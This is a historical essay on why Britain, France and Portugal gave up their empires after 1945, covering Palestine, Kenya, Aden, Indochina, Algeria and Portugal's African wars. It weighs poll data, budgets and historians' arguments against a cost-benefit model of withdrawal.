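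Two deaths had a much larger political effect than most of the earlier ones, as Mack's account of indirect costs would predict. But they came five months after Britain decided to refer the problem to the United Nations, so they cannot explain that decision. They probably had more to do with how Britain left. In September the Cabinet decided to withdraw whether or not Arabs and Jews agreed on what should follow. By then a United Nations committee had recommended partition, which Britain would have had to enforce against Arab opposition. That would have been a strong reason to leave even without the murders. JTA's *British Military Chiefs Called to Emergency Cabinet Session on Palestine Withdrawal* reported that when the United States asked Britain to go on running Palestine during the transition, Attlee gave the service chiefs a few days to produce a final withdrawal plan. The mandate ended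 on 15 May 1948.

### Why the first wave stopped

British leaders had not given up on empire after the withdrawals in Asia and Palestine. Britain's military spending overseas fell from £374 million in 1946 to £113 million in 1948, which made the rest of the empire easier to afford. Malaya's rubber and tin and the Gold Coast's cocoa earned dollars that Britain badly needed. The government recruited more agricultural advisers, engineers and doctors for the colonies. From 1948 it also fought a long war against communist insurgents in Malaya, while promising independence to Malayans who rejected communism.

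Ministers also worried about what they would lose elsewhere by leaving. They read in a UK Cabinet paper of the early 1950s that fewer commitments would mean less influence in Europe, the Commonwealth and Washington, and that nobody could measure the effect of lost prestige. This feared loss is the term L in the rule for a ruler's yearly decision. It depended mostly on what ministers believed, so it could fall quickly if they changed their minds.

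In January 1954, some officials reported that progress towards independence could not "be halted or reversed" and that Britain could control its speed only to a limited extent (Finlayson, 2002, *The Cabinet Committee System and the Development of British Colonial Policy, 1951-1964*). Ministers hardly discussed the report. The committee's chairman, Lord Swinton, told his colleagues in his own paper that it was for Britain to decide how fast the colonies advanced, and the officials' warning reached the Cabinet as an appendix. The prime minister, Winston Churchill, concluded that no decision was needed yet.

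### Suez and the profit-and-loss account

In July 1956 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal. Britain and France invaded in November, in secret agreement with Israel. The United States opposed the invasion and refused to support the pound, and Britain's gold and dollar reserves fell by about $280 million that month. The chancellor, Harold Macmillan, had been one of the operation's strongest supporters, but he now told his colleagues that the country couldn't afford to continue. Britain stopped fighting within days and withdrew its troops in December. Money clearly decided the matter. But Egypt was already independent, and Britain's inability to invade it against American wishes did not stop Britain from governing colonies such as Uganda.

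On 28 January 1957, the month he became prime minister, Macmillan asked for a review of the colonies. He wanted "something like a profit and loss account for each of our Colonial possessions", as quoted in *Future Constitutional Development in the Colonies* (My Global Literature, 2022). He also wanted to know which colonies would soon be ready for independence, and which would demand it so insistently that Britain could not refuse.

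Officials answered in September. Britain was spending more than £50 million a year on colonial development, but the colonies paid five-sixths of their development budgets themselves, from taxes and loans, and spent much of the money on British goods and experts. They also held large sums in London, which helped support the pound. On the other hand, Britain might have to spend money policing them. The officials found the economic arguments "evenly matched" and thought they were unlikely to decide whether any territory should become independent. The Treasury added that holding on to a colony that was ready to leave would do Britain more economic harm than letting it go early on friendly terms. The Cabinet secretary, Norman Brook, warned on behalf of the officials that launching weak and unstable new states would not reflect well on Britain.

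My Global Literature suggests that Macmillan had already decided to speed up decolonization and wanted the review as political cover. That is hard to reconcile with what followed. *The Conservative Government and the End of Empire, 1957-1964* (Hyam and Louis, 2000) concludes that officials rebuffed him and that any hopes he had of moving faster, except in Cyprus, had to wait two years. Finlayson goes further and finds no planned process of decolonization, only a series of timetables that events quickly made useless.

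The 1957 forecast for the next ten years shows how far off they were:

| What officials expected by 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Independence for Nigeria | Independent in 1960 |
| Independence for a West Indies federation | The federation broke up in 1962; Jamaica and Trinidad became independent separately |
| Independence for the Central African Federation | The federation broke up in 1963; Malawi and Zambia became independent in 1964 |
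| Independence for Singapore, if it joined Malaya | Joined Malaysia in 1963 |
| More self-government in Cyprus, Somaliland, Sierra Leone, Tanganyika, Uganda, Kenya and Zanzibar | All independent by the end of 1963 |
| More self-government in The Gambia, British Guiana, Aden and Mauritius | All independent by 1968 |
| More self-government in British Honduras and Gibraltar | British Honduras became independent in 1981; Gibraltar is still British |

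Apart from a warning about African pressure in Uganda, the officials assumed that Britain could control the pace. Finlayson points out that they ignored the effect of one colony on another, since no African leader could ask for less than his neighbours had obtained. Their forecast was badly wrong, but it is useful evidence that the economic case did not point to rapid withdrawal in 1957, because these officials were the people best placed to notice if it had.

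### Had the empire ever paid?

Economic historians have since tried to draw up a similar account for the whole empire. In *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986), Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback compared the profits of several hundred British firms operating at home, in the empire and in foreign countries between 1860 and 1912. The firms in the empire often did better than the rest before about 1880, but generally did no better afterwards.

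Most British overseas investment went outside the empire. Balachandran (1990) describes as familiar the argument that the empire received only a third to two-fifths of it, and that just a tenth went to the dependent colonies, as distinct from self-governing ones such as Canada. People in Britain also paid several times as much per head for defence as people in the colonies. Davis and Huttenback concluded that the empire was a loss for Britain as a whole but benefited a minority of wealthy investors, while the middle classes paid much of the tax.

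The account is weakest on defence. Britain imported much of its food and would have needed a large navy even without colonies, so charging most of the navy to the empire is misleading. The economic historian Avner Offer also argued that British defence spending was not unusually heavy for a great power, once one counts the hidden cost of conscription in countries such as France and Germany, and that the empire repaid some of the cost with soldiers and supplies in the First World War. Another problem is that nobody knows what British trade would have looked like if other powers had taken the same territories and put tariffs around them.

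More recent estimates don't settle the argument. In *The Economic Case Against Colonialism*, published by the IEA, a British free-market think tank, the economist Kristian Niemietz estimates that colonial trade made up between 7 and 15 percent of Britain's economy at its peak, and thinks much of it would have happened without British rule. That is a modest share, but few governments would lightly risk losing even 7 percent of their economy.

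Even if Davis and Huttenback are right that the empire had stopped paying by the 1880s, this does little to explain why Britain decided to leave in 1947 or 1960. Britain was still adding to the empire in the 1880s, and it tolerated the loss for more than sixty years. Their finding about who benefited may be more useful, because people who profit from an empire can defend it for a long time against the interests of the majority, but only while they have influence with the government.

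### Kenya, Hola and Macleod's hurry

In April 1957 the government announced that it would stop calling up conscripts at the end of 1960 and shrink the armed forces from about 690,000 to 375,000. It wanted to save money, free workers for industry and rely more on nuclear weapons. France then had more than 400,000 soldiers in Algeria alone, so Britain was giving up the means to fight a war of that size. But the September forecast shows that its planners did not expect this to end the empire quickly. Ending conscription limited what later ministers could do, but there is little sign that the government did it to leave Africa.

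Conscript deaths were not driving Britain out either. The main revolt in British Africa, the Mau Mau rising in Kenya, killed few British soldiers and 32 white settlers. The rebels were mostly Kikuyu, a people who had lost land to white settlers. The government declared an emergency in 1952 and had largely beaten the rebels by the end of 1956. By the official count, its forces killed more than 11,000 of them. Its courts hanged more than a thousand, and it detained tens of thousands of people and moved over a million Kikuyu into guarded villages.

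Kenya fits poorly with Merom's argument that democracies find such brutality extremely difficult to sustain. Britain was a democracy with a free press, yet it used a great deal of violence there for several years with little political trouble at home. Most of the victims were African, most of the men fighting for the government were African too, and officials concealed much of what happened in the camps.

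The concealment failed in 1959. On 3 March guards at the Hola camp in Kenya beat eleven detainees to death for refusing to work. The authorities first suggested that the men had died after drinking water, but an inquest found that they had died of their injuries. Also on 3 March, the governor of Nyasaland, now Malawi, declared an emergency and arrested the leaders of the nationalist movement, alleging that they had planned to murder Europeans. His forces killed about fifty Africans. Barbara Castle, the chairman of the Labour Party, wrote in *Labour and Central Africa* that the crisis she had expected in the region in 1960 had come early.

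The government sent a judge, Lord Devlin, to investigate Nyasaland. In July he reported that there had been no murder plot and that the territory was, at least temporarily, a police state. The government rejected his main conclusions. In the Commons debate on Hola that month, Enoch Powell, a Conservative, made some of the harshest criticism, saying that Britain could not apply one standard of responsibility in Africa and another at home.

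Few voters seem to have cared enough about the scandals to change their vote, and the Conservatives won the October 1959 election with a majority of 100. The scandals did affect politicians, who could now foresee having to defend more deaths like these for years. According to Goldsworthy's *Colonial Affairs in British Politics, 1945-1959* (1968), the re-elected government pushed decolonization through quickly despite knowing that many special interests would suffer. Hyam and Louis think the size of the victory made this possible by strengthening Macmillan's position. Voters' weariness with the empire is an unlikely explanation for the withdrawal, since a government responding to it would not usually wait until after an election.

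Macmillan gave the Colonial Office to Iain Macleod, who later said that Hola had convinced him the old methods of governing Africa could not go on. Macleod wrote in 1964 that he had deliberately speeded up independence because he believed any other policy would have led to terrible bloodshed. The French war in Algeria was a warning to him. Early in 1960 he called a conference on Kenya in London and secured a constitution that gave Africans a majority in the legislature. Kenya became independent in 1963.

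This is the best British evidence that leaders may leave early to avoid a war they have seen another country suffer. It is partly Macleod's own later justification, and we would expect him to prefer a humane motive. But the other explanations are weak. Britain had already paid for beating the Mau Mau, and its garrison in Kenya was losing hardly any men. Leaving cost money too, since Britain helped to finance the purchase of settlers' land for African farmers. British leaders now expected more harm from ruling without consent, much of it political and moral rather than financial. Macleod could not hand over Southern Rhodesia, where white settlers already ran the government and had no intention of giving it up.

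### Aden and the withdrawal from east of Suez

Britain had one of its main overseas bases at Aden, a port at the southern tip of Arabia, and used it to protect Kuwait and other oil-producing states in the Gulf. Finlayson finds that strategy completely determined British policy there. In July 1964 Conservative ministers agreed to make Aden and the surrounding states independent in 1968 but keep the base.

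Their officials were more doubtful. One study group already assumed that Arab nationalism would force Britain out of the base by 1970. Officials warned that staying would mean continued subversion and perhaps a hostile government, while a forced departure would damage British prestige. Leaving would also require more spending at first, to support the local rulers Britain had relied on. Finlayson judges that ministers paid attention to conditions in a colony mainly when they suited British plans.

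The Labour government that took office in October 1964 announced in February 1966 that it would give up the base and keep no forces in Aden after independence, mainly to hold down defence spending. In terms of the earlier rule, L had collapsed, so little remained to justify the cost of fighting in the streets. The announcement also meant that nobody would protect the local rulers after 1968, which gave their soldiers and officials good reason to make terms with the nationalists. In June 1967 local police and soldiers mutinied and killed more than twenty British soldiers in a single day. The last British troops left on 29 November, and the National Liberation Front, which had been fighting them, took over.

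Eleven days earlier the government had devalued the pound from $2.80 to $2.40 after years of trying to avoid it. The decision on Aden was by then well over a year old, so devaluation did not cause it, but it did affect British plans further east. In July 1967 the government had planned to leave its bases in Singapore and Malaysia by the mid-1970s. In January 1968 the prime minister, Harold Wilson, announced that Britain would leave them, and the Persian Gulf as well, by the end of 1971. The chronology in *Britain's crisis of confidence* shows that the defence reviews of 1965–67 had started revising the British role in South-East Asia before the pound fell. The financial crisis brought the withdrawal forward and added the Gulf to it.

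Britain left the Gulf for more than financial reasons. The garrison there cost only about £12 million a year, and the ruler of Abu Dhabi offered to pay for it himself. The defence secretary, Denis Healey, refused, saying he did not want British soldiers hired out to Arab sheikhs. The Cabinet was also preparing to bring back prescription charges and postpone raising the school-leaving age, and Labour MPs would not have accepted those cuts if Britain had kept its military role overseas.

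## Why did France leave Algeria after winning the battles?

France fought two long colonial wars after 1945 and lost both territories. In Indochina it fought without conscripts and largely with American money, and the war ended within three months of a battlefield defeat. In Algeria it paid for the war with its own money and sent more than a million conscripts and reservists. The French army had largely broken up the rebel forces inside Algeria two years before France left.

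### Indochina: a defeat few people wanted to reverse

France fought in Indochina with professional soldiers from France, foreign volunteers in the Legion, men from North and West Africa, and Indochinese recruits. Roughly 20,000 men from France itself died there in eight years. People at home paid limited attention to the war. In February 1954, only 23 percent said they regularly followed it in the newspapers, and 32 percent said they never did, according to Ifop's *1945-1954 : La Guerre d'Indochine* (2014), a collection of the French polling institute's surveys.

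Support for continuing the war had collapsed by then. The share of people who wanted to restore order by force fell from 37 percent in July 1947 to 15 percent in May 1953 and 7 percent in February 1954, when 60 percent wanted to negotiate or simply bring the troops home. But in April 1951, after General Jean de Lattre de Tassigny had taken command and won several battles, more people wanted to send reinforcements than to withdraw. Many people were evidently willing to back the war when it seemed to be going well and required little of them.

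In November 1953 French paratroops occupied Dien Bien Phu, a valley near the border with Laos, hoping to draw the Viet Minh into a battle that French guns and aircraft would win. The Viet Minh hauled heavy artillery through the mountains, made the airstrip unusable and overran the last main positions on 7 May 1954, after 57 days of fighting. France had already agreed in February, before the siege began, to discuss Indochina at an international conference in Geneva.

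This looks like political attrition in Mack's sense, but the military side deserves more weight than his figure of 3 percent suggests. The garrison included many of the best parachute and Legion battalions in Indochina. The French were also losing control of the countryside around Hanoi, and would probably have needed conscripts to restore their position. Pierre Mendès France, who became prime minister in June, gave himself until 20 July to obtain a ceasefire. The alternative was to send conscripts. He got the ceasefire, and 58 percent told Ifop that the terms were the best France could have hoped for in the circumstances. The defeat determined when France left and how much it had to concede. It was final because hardly anyone in France wanted to send conscripts to reverse it.

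### Conscripts in Algeria

The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt in Algeria on 1 November 1954, less than six months after Dien Bien Phu fell. The government could send conscripts because Algeria was legally part of France. France had fewer than 60,000 soldiers in Algeria when the revolt began, about 200,000 at the start of 1956 and about 400,000 a year later.

Guy Mollet, a Socialist prime minister who had campaigned on a promise to seek peace, ordered most of this increase. When he visited Algiers in February 1956, settlers pelted him with tomatoes, and he dropped the liberal general he had chosen to govern Algeria. In March the National Assembly gave his government special powers there by 455 votes to 76, with the Communists voting in favour. Mollet recalled reservists and kept conscripts in uniform for up to 28 months instead of 18.

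About 25,000 French soldiers died in Algeria during the war, around a third of them from accidents and illness. Roughly half of the dead were conscripts or recalled reservists, and about one in every hundred conscripts and reservists who served died.

The French public never liked sending conscripts to Algeria. In April 1956, 48 percent opposed sending most conscripts there and 37 percent accepted it, according to Ifop's *De 1955 à 1959, l’évolution de l’opinion sur la situation en Algérie* (2014). Almost exactly as many as opposed it refused to pay higher taxes for the war. Only 21 percent would accept all three of higher taxes, the dispatch of conscripts and the recall of older men, and 32 percent rejected all three. In this sense, the war already required more than most people were willing to give before most of the casualties had occurred.

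The government sent the conscripts anyway and met little organized resistance. Some reservists refused to board their trains or pulled the emergency cord to stop them, and in a few towns crowds came out to support them. The protests had faded by the summer of 1956. The Socialists were running the war, and the Communists had just voted for the special powers. Opposition was also concentrated among Communist supporters, and the other parties would not work with the Communists. In 1957, 89 percent of Communist supporters preferred independence to crushing the rebellion, compared with 31 percent of Socialist supporters.

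The polls do not show a steady rise in war-weariness:

| Date | Question | For talks or independence | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1956 | If things got much worse: negotiate independence, or use every military means? | 39% | 39% |
| July 1956 | Same question | 45% | 23% |
| July 1957 | Grant full independence, or try to crush the rebellion? | 38% | 36% |
| January 1958 | Should the government seek talks with the rebel leaders about a ceasefire? | 56% | 25% |
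| August 1958 | Will Algeria have to be given independence sooner or later? | 41% | 36% |
| February 1959 | Same question | 51% | 29% |
| January 1961 | Referendum on self-determination | 75% of votes cast | 25% |
| April 1962 | Referendum on the peace agreement | 91% of votes cast | 9% |

The poll figures are a rough guide because the questions changed. People were more willing to talk to the rebels than to grant them independence. In July 1957, when Ifop offered a middle option, only 18 percent chose complete independence, while 34 percent wanted Algeria to govern itself within the French Republic and 36 percent wanted it to be made up of ordinary French departments with equal rights for Muslims.

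### The Battle of Algiers and torture

In the autumn of 1956 the FLN began planting bombs in cafés and other public places in the European quarters of Algiers. In January 1957 the government gave police powers in the city to General Jacques Massu and several thousand paratroopers. They searched the Muslim districts house by house, arrested large numbers of people and systematically tortured suspects to find other members of the network. By October they had destroyed the FLN's organization in Algiers. Paul Teitgen, a senior official responsible for the police there, resigned in protest and counted more than 3,000 people who had disappeared in custody. Historians have disputed his total, but not the fact that many prisoners were killed.

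Reports of these methods soon reached France through priests, returning conscripts and a few officers. General Jacques de Bollardière asked to leave his command, and the army confined him to a fortress for sixty days after he criticized the methods in public. In February 1958 Henri Alleg, a Communist newspaper editor, published *La Question*, an account of his torture by paratroopers. It sold tens of thousands of copies before the government seized it.

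The revelations about torture shocked many writers, students, churchmen and officials, but they did not turn the majority against the war. Between July 1956 and July 1957 the share of people who preferred to crush the rebellion rose from 23 to 36 percent, although the later question was worded slightly differently. In January 1958 far more people thought the situation had improved than thought it had worsened, and only 3 percent named Algeria as their most important personal problem. None of these questions mentioned torture, so they don't measure how many people disapproved of it without saying so.

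This fits poorly with Merom's account, in which educated moral critics make brutality too politically damaging for a democracy to sustain. France had such critics, and the war went on for several years despite them. Durez (2021), in *De Gaulle et l'Algérie*, cites a list of the main centres of opposition: the left, newspapers such as *Le Monde* and *L'Express*, students, left-wing Christians, and conservatives who thought the empire was a waste of money. He judges that in 1958 the army had more influence than all of them.

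The critics had more effect on what France could do later. In *A Time to Decide*, an April 1961 report from Paris, Gillie thought that France could not possibly go back to Massu's methods, even if the Muslim population began mass protests. If so, the scandal had made it harder to repeat the victory in Algiers.

### May 1958: the army brings down the government

In February 1958, after FLN fighters based in Tunisia had fired on a French plane, French aircraft bombed the Tunisian village of Sakiet Sidi Youssef and killed about seventy people. The United States and Britain sent mediators, and the Assembly brought down the government that had accepted their help. On 13 May, as deputies in Paris met to approve a new prime minister who was open to negotiations, a crowd of settlers stormed the government building in Algiers. Massu announced a committee of public safety. Eleven days later paratroops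 from Algeria took control of Corsica, and officers prepared to land in Paris.

On 1 June 1958 the Assembly made Charles de Gaulle prime minister. He had led the Free French in the Second World War and had been out of office since 1946. In an Ifop poll that August, 55 percent of people said the army's part in these events had been useful to France, and 17 percent said it had been harmful. In the autumn voters approved a constitution that greatly strengthened the presidency, and de Gaulle became president in January 1959.

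After the crisis, a French government that tried to leave Algeria had to fear its own army as well as the settlers. In the earlier rule, this threat greatly increased L, because a government that left might lose power in Paris. The army also expected de Gaulle to keep Algeria, and at first he encouraged that expectation. In June 1958 he told a crowd in Algiers that he had understood them, and at Mostaganem he said "Long live French Algeria".

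### Challe breaks the rebel army

General Maurice Challe took command in Algeria in December 1958. An electrified fence along the Tunisian border already made it very hard for the FLN to send men and weapons to its units inside the country. From February 1959 Challe concentrated his best troops, mostly paratroopers and Legionnaires, in one region at a time and kept them there until the local rebel units had broken up. He also relied much more on harkis, Muslim auxiliaries who knew the terrain and could track the guerrillas. By 1960 the FLN's forces inside Algeria had lost perhaps half their strength, and most of the rest were hiding in small groups, short of ammunition.

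The army also emptied much of the countryside to stop villagers from feeding or sheltering the rebels. Rungis (1960) reported in *Le plan de Constantine* that the army had moved more than a million people into camps, but later estimates are nearer two million.

There is no agreed figure for how many Algerians died in the war. The Algerian government has long said 1.5 million. The historians Xavier Yacono and Charles-Robert Ageron, working mainly from censuses, put the number below 300,000, and other census-based estimates run to 400,000 or more. Even the lowest estimate is about ten times the number of French soldiers killed, and Algeria's population was around a fifth the size of France's.

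De Gaulle combined the offensives with the Constantine Plan, a five-year programme of schools, housing and industry announced in October 1958. Rungis wrote for the newspaper of a small socialist party that opposed the war, but he credited the plan with putting 280,000 more children into primary school within two years. He found, however, that it had won France little political support. For example, the state had bought 250,000 hectares of farmland to rent or sell to Muslim peasants, but almost nobody came forward because the FLN had declared its opposition.

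Challe had greatly improved the army's position, but he had raised p, the chance of ending the revolt, much less. Peasants were still either loyal to the beaten guerrillas or afraid of them. Thousands of FLN soldiers remained out of reach in Tunisia and Morocco, and foreign governments were beginning to recognize the FLN's provisional government.

### Did de Gaulle plan to leave?

On 16 September 1959 de Gaulle announced that Algerians would eventually vote on their own future. He offered them secession, complete integration into France, or government by Algerians in close union with France, and made clear that he preferred the last.

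Durez attributes this decision to pressure from abroad. In September 1958 de Gaulle had proposed that France, the United States and Britain jointly direct Western strategy worldwide. Durez, following the historians Irwin Wall and Matthew Connelly, thinks his main aim was to commit the Americans to French policy in North Africa. The United States abstained from a United Nations vote on a resolution hostile to France. De Gaulle then withdrew the French Mediterranean fleet from NATO command, but in August 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower told his advisers that he would not give in to "blackmail".

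France had a weak bargaining position. It had sixteen divisions in Algeria and only four in Europe, and it did not yet have nuclear weapons. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was threatening West Berlin, which France could not defend without American help. France's remaining African colonies were also growing restless, and the war was making it harder to keep them on friendly terms. That August de Gaulle told his prime minister, Michel Debré, that they had to think of the United Nations.

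This explains the timing well. Durez goes further and concludes that de Gaulle was responding only to outside pressure, because domestic pressure favoured keeping Algeria. The army and the settlers did press to keep it, but the wider public did not. In February 1959, 52 percent favoured negotiations with the FLN and 27 percent opposed them. The share who named Algeria as their most important personal problem had risen from 3 to 14 percent in a year. De Gaulle had little reason to fear the voters if he left, though they were not forcing him to.

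Historians have long disagreed about what de Gaulle intended when he returned to power. In his memoirs he wrote that he had meant to withdraw all along, and in April 1961 he told journalists that he had long been convinced Algerian independence was inevitable. Alain Peyrefitte, later one of his ministers, recorded a conversation in March 1959 in which de Gaulle ridiculed integration, saying that his village would end up with mosques. This suggests that he did not want millions of Muslims as fellow citizens. But Peyrefitte published the conversation only in 1994, and de Gaulle may have rejected integration while still wanting to keep control of Algeria in some other way. Wall argues, contrary to the memoirs, that de Gaulle tried to the end to preserve French sovereignty.

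According to Durez, most historians think de Gaulle no longer believed in integration but wanted to avoid complete separation, probably through some form of association. His actions fit this view best. He spent a year quarrelling with his allies to win support for the French position, which would make little sense if he had already decided to give Algeria up. He insisted on a ceasefire before any negotiations, and later dropped the demand. He tried to keep the Sahara, where French companies had found oil and gas, until September 1961. So he probably returned to power with a fairly clear idea of which burdens he would not accept, and learned over the next three years how little he could keep without accepting them.

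### Barricades, crowds and a referendum

The settlers saw the announcement as a betrayal. In January 1960 de Gaulle recalled Massu, who had criticized his policy in a newspaper interview. Settlers put up barricades in Algiers and shot fourteen gendarmes dead, while the paratroopers nearby did little to stop them. Challe asked de Gaulle to declare for integration, and most of his military chiefs and several ministers wanted a compromise. De Gaulle refused, and the barricades came down after a week.

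In November 1960 de Gaulle spoke for the first time of an "Algerian Republic", and the following month he toured the country. Settlers rioted, and then very large Muslim crowds came out in Algiers and other cities, many carrying FLN flags. Soldiers, police and settlers killed more than a hundred people. The French army had defeated the FLN in Algiers three years earlier, but the crowds made it hard to believe that most Muslims wanted French rule.

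On 8 January 1961, 75 percent of the votes cast in France were for self-determination. Ifop's *Accords d'Evian* (2012) records that by April public support for negotiations with the FLN had also reached three-quarters. The French government and the FLN arranged to meet that month at Evian, on Lake Geneva, but the FLN withdrew after a French minister said he would also consult a rival nationalist party.

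### Decolonization as an interest

De Gaulle held a press conference on 11 April 1961 without the negotiations it was meant to accompany. Gillie noted that he insisted, rightly enough, that the French army effectively controlled most of Algeria. But he also said that "decolonization is our interest and therefore our policy" (quoted in Ressi's *Cinquième République sous de Gaulle*). He asked why France should cling to costly, bloody and hopeless forms of rule when the country itself needed to be completely renewed.

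The war was costly. Rungis put the official military credits for Algeria at 320 billion old francs in 1956, 380 billion in 1957, and 500 to 600 billion a year in 1959 and 1960. By then the government had spread the costs over several budgets, which made them hard to trace. His own estimate, which added items such as aircraft, prisons, camps and military roads, was 500 billion for 1956 and 1,000 billion for 1960. Total state spending was about 6,000 billion a year, so the war took between a tenth and a sixth of the budget. Rungis opposed the war, and his higher figure depends on how much equipment the army would have bought anyway.

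Still, the timing doesn't fit a retreat forced by lack of money. In 1957 and early 1958, the recall of reservists had left factories short of workers, prices were rising fast and France was running out of foreign currency. De Gaulle devalued the franc and cut spending at the end of 1958. The finances recovered, and France could afford the war more easily in 1961 than in 1957. In a statement of May 1962, reproduced in *Press Conferences Charles de Gaulle*, he listed his foreign policy aims as shedding increasingly useless and expensive obligations overseas, building up Western Europe, and creating a modern national force, by which he chiefly meant nuclear weapons. Algeria was using up soldiers and money that he wanted for the last two aims.

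Ten years earlier, few people in French politics would have reasoned this way. Coquery-Vidrovitch (2010) writes in *L'opinion française et la décolonisation de l'Afrique noire* that just after the Second World War no party in France, not even the Communists, was ready to consider independence for the colonies. The economic argument against empire became respectable on the right in the mid-1950s. Raymond Cartier, a journalist at the mass-circulation magazine *Paris Match*, toured French Africa in 1956 and reported that France was spending heavily on roads, ports and hospitals there while it lacked them at home. He pointed out that the Netherlands was prospering after losing Indonesia. Cartier was writing mainly about Africa south of the Sahara, but readers could easily apply his argument to Algeria.

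Raymond Aron did apply it to Algeria. He was a sociologist and a columnist on the conservative newspaper *Le Figaro*, and in *La Tragédie algérienne* (1957) he deliberately argued from French interests and mostly set morality aside. He thought independence was unavoidable. Integration would oblige France to extend its wages and social benefits to a much poorer and rapidly growing population, and to seat a large bloc of Algerian deputies in its parliament. He thought France would do better to spend the money resettling the settlers who chose to leave. According to Rungis's figures, 60 percent of Algeria's people lived on about 30,000 old francs a year in 1960, roughly an eighth of the average French income of about 1952.

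Many French people seem to have approved of integrating Algeria while doubting that it would happen. In August 1958, 52 percent told Ifop that integration with equal rights would be a good thing, but only 40 percent thought it possible. Of those who approved of integration, 35 percent expected Algeria to become independent sooner or later.

Later historians have examined whether Cartier was right. Jacques Marseille set out to show that French capitalism had needed the empire, but concluded in *Empire colonial et capitalisme français* (1984) that this had stopped being true around 1930. Declining industries such as cotton textiles depended on protected colonial markets, while more modern firms needed them less and less. By the 1950s much of French business could do without the colonies, and in his view they were a burden on the taxpayer. This helps explain why the owners of large firms did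 so little to resist leaving.

Élise Huillery's *The Black Man's Burden* (2014) reached a very different result for French West Africa. Using colonial budgets, she found that the colony took only 0.29 percent of French public spending on average, most of it for military and administrative costs. French taxpayers supplied about 2 percent of the colony's public revenue, and the salaries of French officials weighed heavily on African taxpayers. She argues that Marseille had largely inferred French subsidies from the colonies' trade deficits instead of finding them in the accounts. Her method seems better, but her average covers a long period before the development programmes Cartier complained about, and Algeria after 1954 was far more expensive than West Africa had ever been. Cartier was probably right about the expense of Algeria in 1960, though not about most of the empire's history.

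### The generals' revolt

Early on 22 April 1961, a regiment of Foreign Legion paratroopers seized the main buildings in Algiers. Challe, who had left his command the year before, led the revolt with three other generals, Raoul Salan, Edmond Jouhaud and André Zeller. They meant to keep Algeria, finish off the rebellion and present France with a victory.

The Swiss consul in Algiers described the next four days in a dispatch printed in Diplomatic Documents of Switzerland (2007). Settlers drove through the streets sounding their horns in celebration. One of their deputies had earlier told a Spanish diplomat that a coup would work because people in France cared only about their own peace and would not react. But the generals had no prominent politician in Paris on their side and little idea how to supply Algeria. A senior official of the Bank of Algeria told the consul that petrol, medicines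 and milk would soon run out if France kept up its blockade. At the generals' main rally the foreign consuls counted at most 20,000 people and saw no Muslims.

Most of the army in Algeria consisted of conscripts, many of whom owned transistor radios. On the evening of 23 April they heard de Gaulle forbid every soldier to carry out the generals' orders. In many units conscripts refused to obey rebel officers, drained fuel from vehicles, cut communications or stayed in their barracks. In some they locked their officers up. On the night of 25 April gendarmes and conscript troops converged on the centre of Algiers, and the paratroopers withdrew. Challe gave himself up and went to prison.

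The conscripts' refusal to support the revolt made it hopeless. Challe could take Algiers with a few professional regiments, but he needed the other 400,000 men to guard the frontiers, run the transport and police the countryside. De Gaulle's supporters soon credited the conscripts and their radios with saving the Republic, but this is partly a legend. Many conscripts just waited, and several senior commanders, including the one in Oran, had refused to join the revolt before de Gaulle's broadcast.

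Conscription made the war unpopular with families in France, although not enough to end it in 1956 or 1957. In 1961 it also kept the officers most determined to stay in Algeria from using the army to do so. The army was the main reason a French government might have been afraid to leave, and after the revolt failed in April, de Gaulle had much less to fear from the army. The consul expected the failed revolt to hasten independence, and it did.

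### Evian and the settlers' last resistance

Talks opened at Evian on 20 May 1961 and broke down twice, mainly over the Sahara. After de Gaulle gave up France's claim to it, secret meetings in February 1962 led to a final conference and an agreement on 18 March. France recognized Algeria's right to independence, subject to a vote. It kept the naval base at Mers el-Kebir for fifteen years, nuclear test sites in the desert for five, and favourable terms for its oil companies. The agreement guaranteed the settlers' rights and property.

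Many settlers had by then put their hopes in the Secret Army Organization (OAS), which Salan led after the failed revolt. It bombed and shot Muslims, officials and French supporters of the agreement, and killed some 2,000 people. It wanted to provoke the FLN into breaking the ceasefire, so that the French army would have to fight again. Instead the army fought the OAS. On 26 March French troops fired on a crowd of unarmed settlers in the rue d'Isly in Algiers and killed about fifty of them.

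The violence destroyed what chance the settlers had of staying. Around 700,000 left in 1962, most of them within a few months, and the guarantees were soon worthless. France also disarmed most of its harkis and left them behind. The victors killed many of them; estimates range from 10,000 to more than 100,000.

In March 1962, 82 percent of people polled in France by Ifop were satisfied with the agreement, although 45 percent thought it bad for the Europeans of Algeria and only 18 percent thought it good for them. Half believed that France could have reached the same result sooner. Most people also objected to paying towards compensation for the settlers who had lost their homes.

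## Why did Portugal's own army end its empire in 1974?

Portugal fought independence movements in Africa for thirteen years, longer than France had fought in either Indochina or Algeria. It was a dictatorship with fewer than nine million people at home. António de Oliveira Salazar became prime minister in 1932 and built the New State regime, which censored the press, jailed its opponents and held elections that the opposition could not win. In 1968 an accident disabled Salazar, and Marcello Caetano replaced him.

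Street protest was small. Junior army officers overthrew the government on 25 April 1974. By November 1975 all of Portugal's African colonies were independent.

### Three wars at once

The fighting began in Angola in 1961. In March rebels in the north killed several hundred settlers and a larger number of African plantation workers, and the army and settler militias killed many thousands of Africans in response. Guerrillas started a second war in January 1963 in Guinea, a small West African colony now called Guinea-Bissau, and a third in Mozambique in September 1964.

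| | Angola | Guinea | Mozambique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese troops in 1973 | 65,600 | 32,000 | 51,500 |
| Share recruited locally | 42% | 20% | 54% |
| Deaths among the troops over the whole war | 3,300 | 2,100 | 3,000 |
| Deaths in combat | 1,300 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| White population, early 1970s | about 300,000 | a few thousand | about 200,000 |

The troop numbers in the table add up to 149,000, the same total Olivas Osuna (2014) gives in *The deep roots of the Carnation Revolution*. He puts the entire armed forces at 217,000 in 1974. He counts African troops separately, but the table uses the army's own figures, which include African troops in regular units. About half of the 8,300 deaths were from accidents or illness. Relative to population, Portugal lost about three times as many soldiers as the United States did in Vietnam, though some of the dead were African recruits and the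 losses came over thirteen years.

*The Financial Costs of the Portuguese Colonial War, 1961-1974* (Ferraz, 2021) estimates that the special spending most directly tied to the war averaged 22 percent of state expenditure and 3.1 percent of GDP. The French news site Mediapart gives 40 percent of the budget, which probably includes all military spending. Even the lower estimate exceeds the share of its budget that France spent on Algeria, between a tenth and a sixth, and Portugal paid for much longer. From 1962, the government raised some of the money through an extra 10 percent tax on certain companies' profits. ISEG's *The colonial war tax that didn't die with April 25* records traces of the tax as late as 1991.

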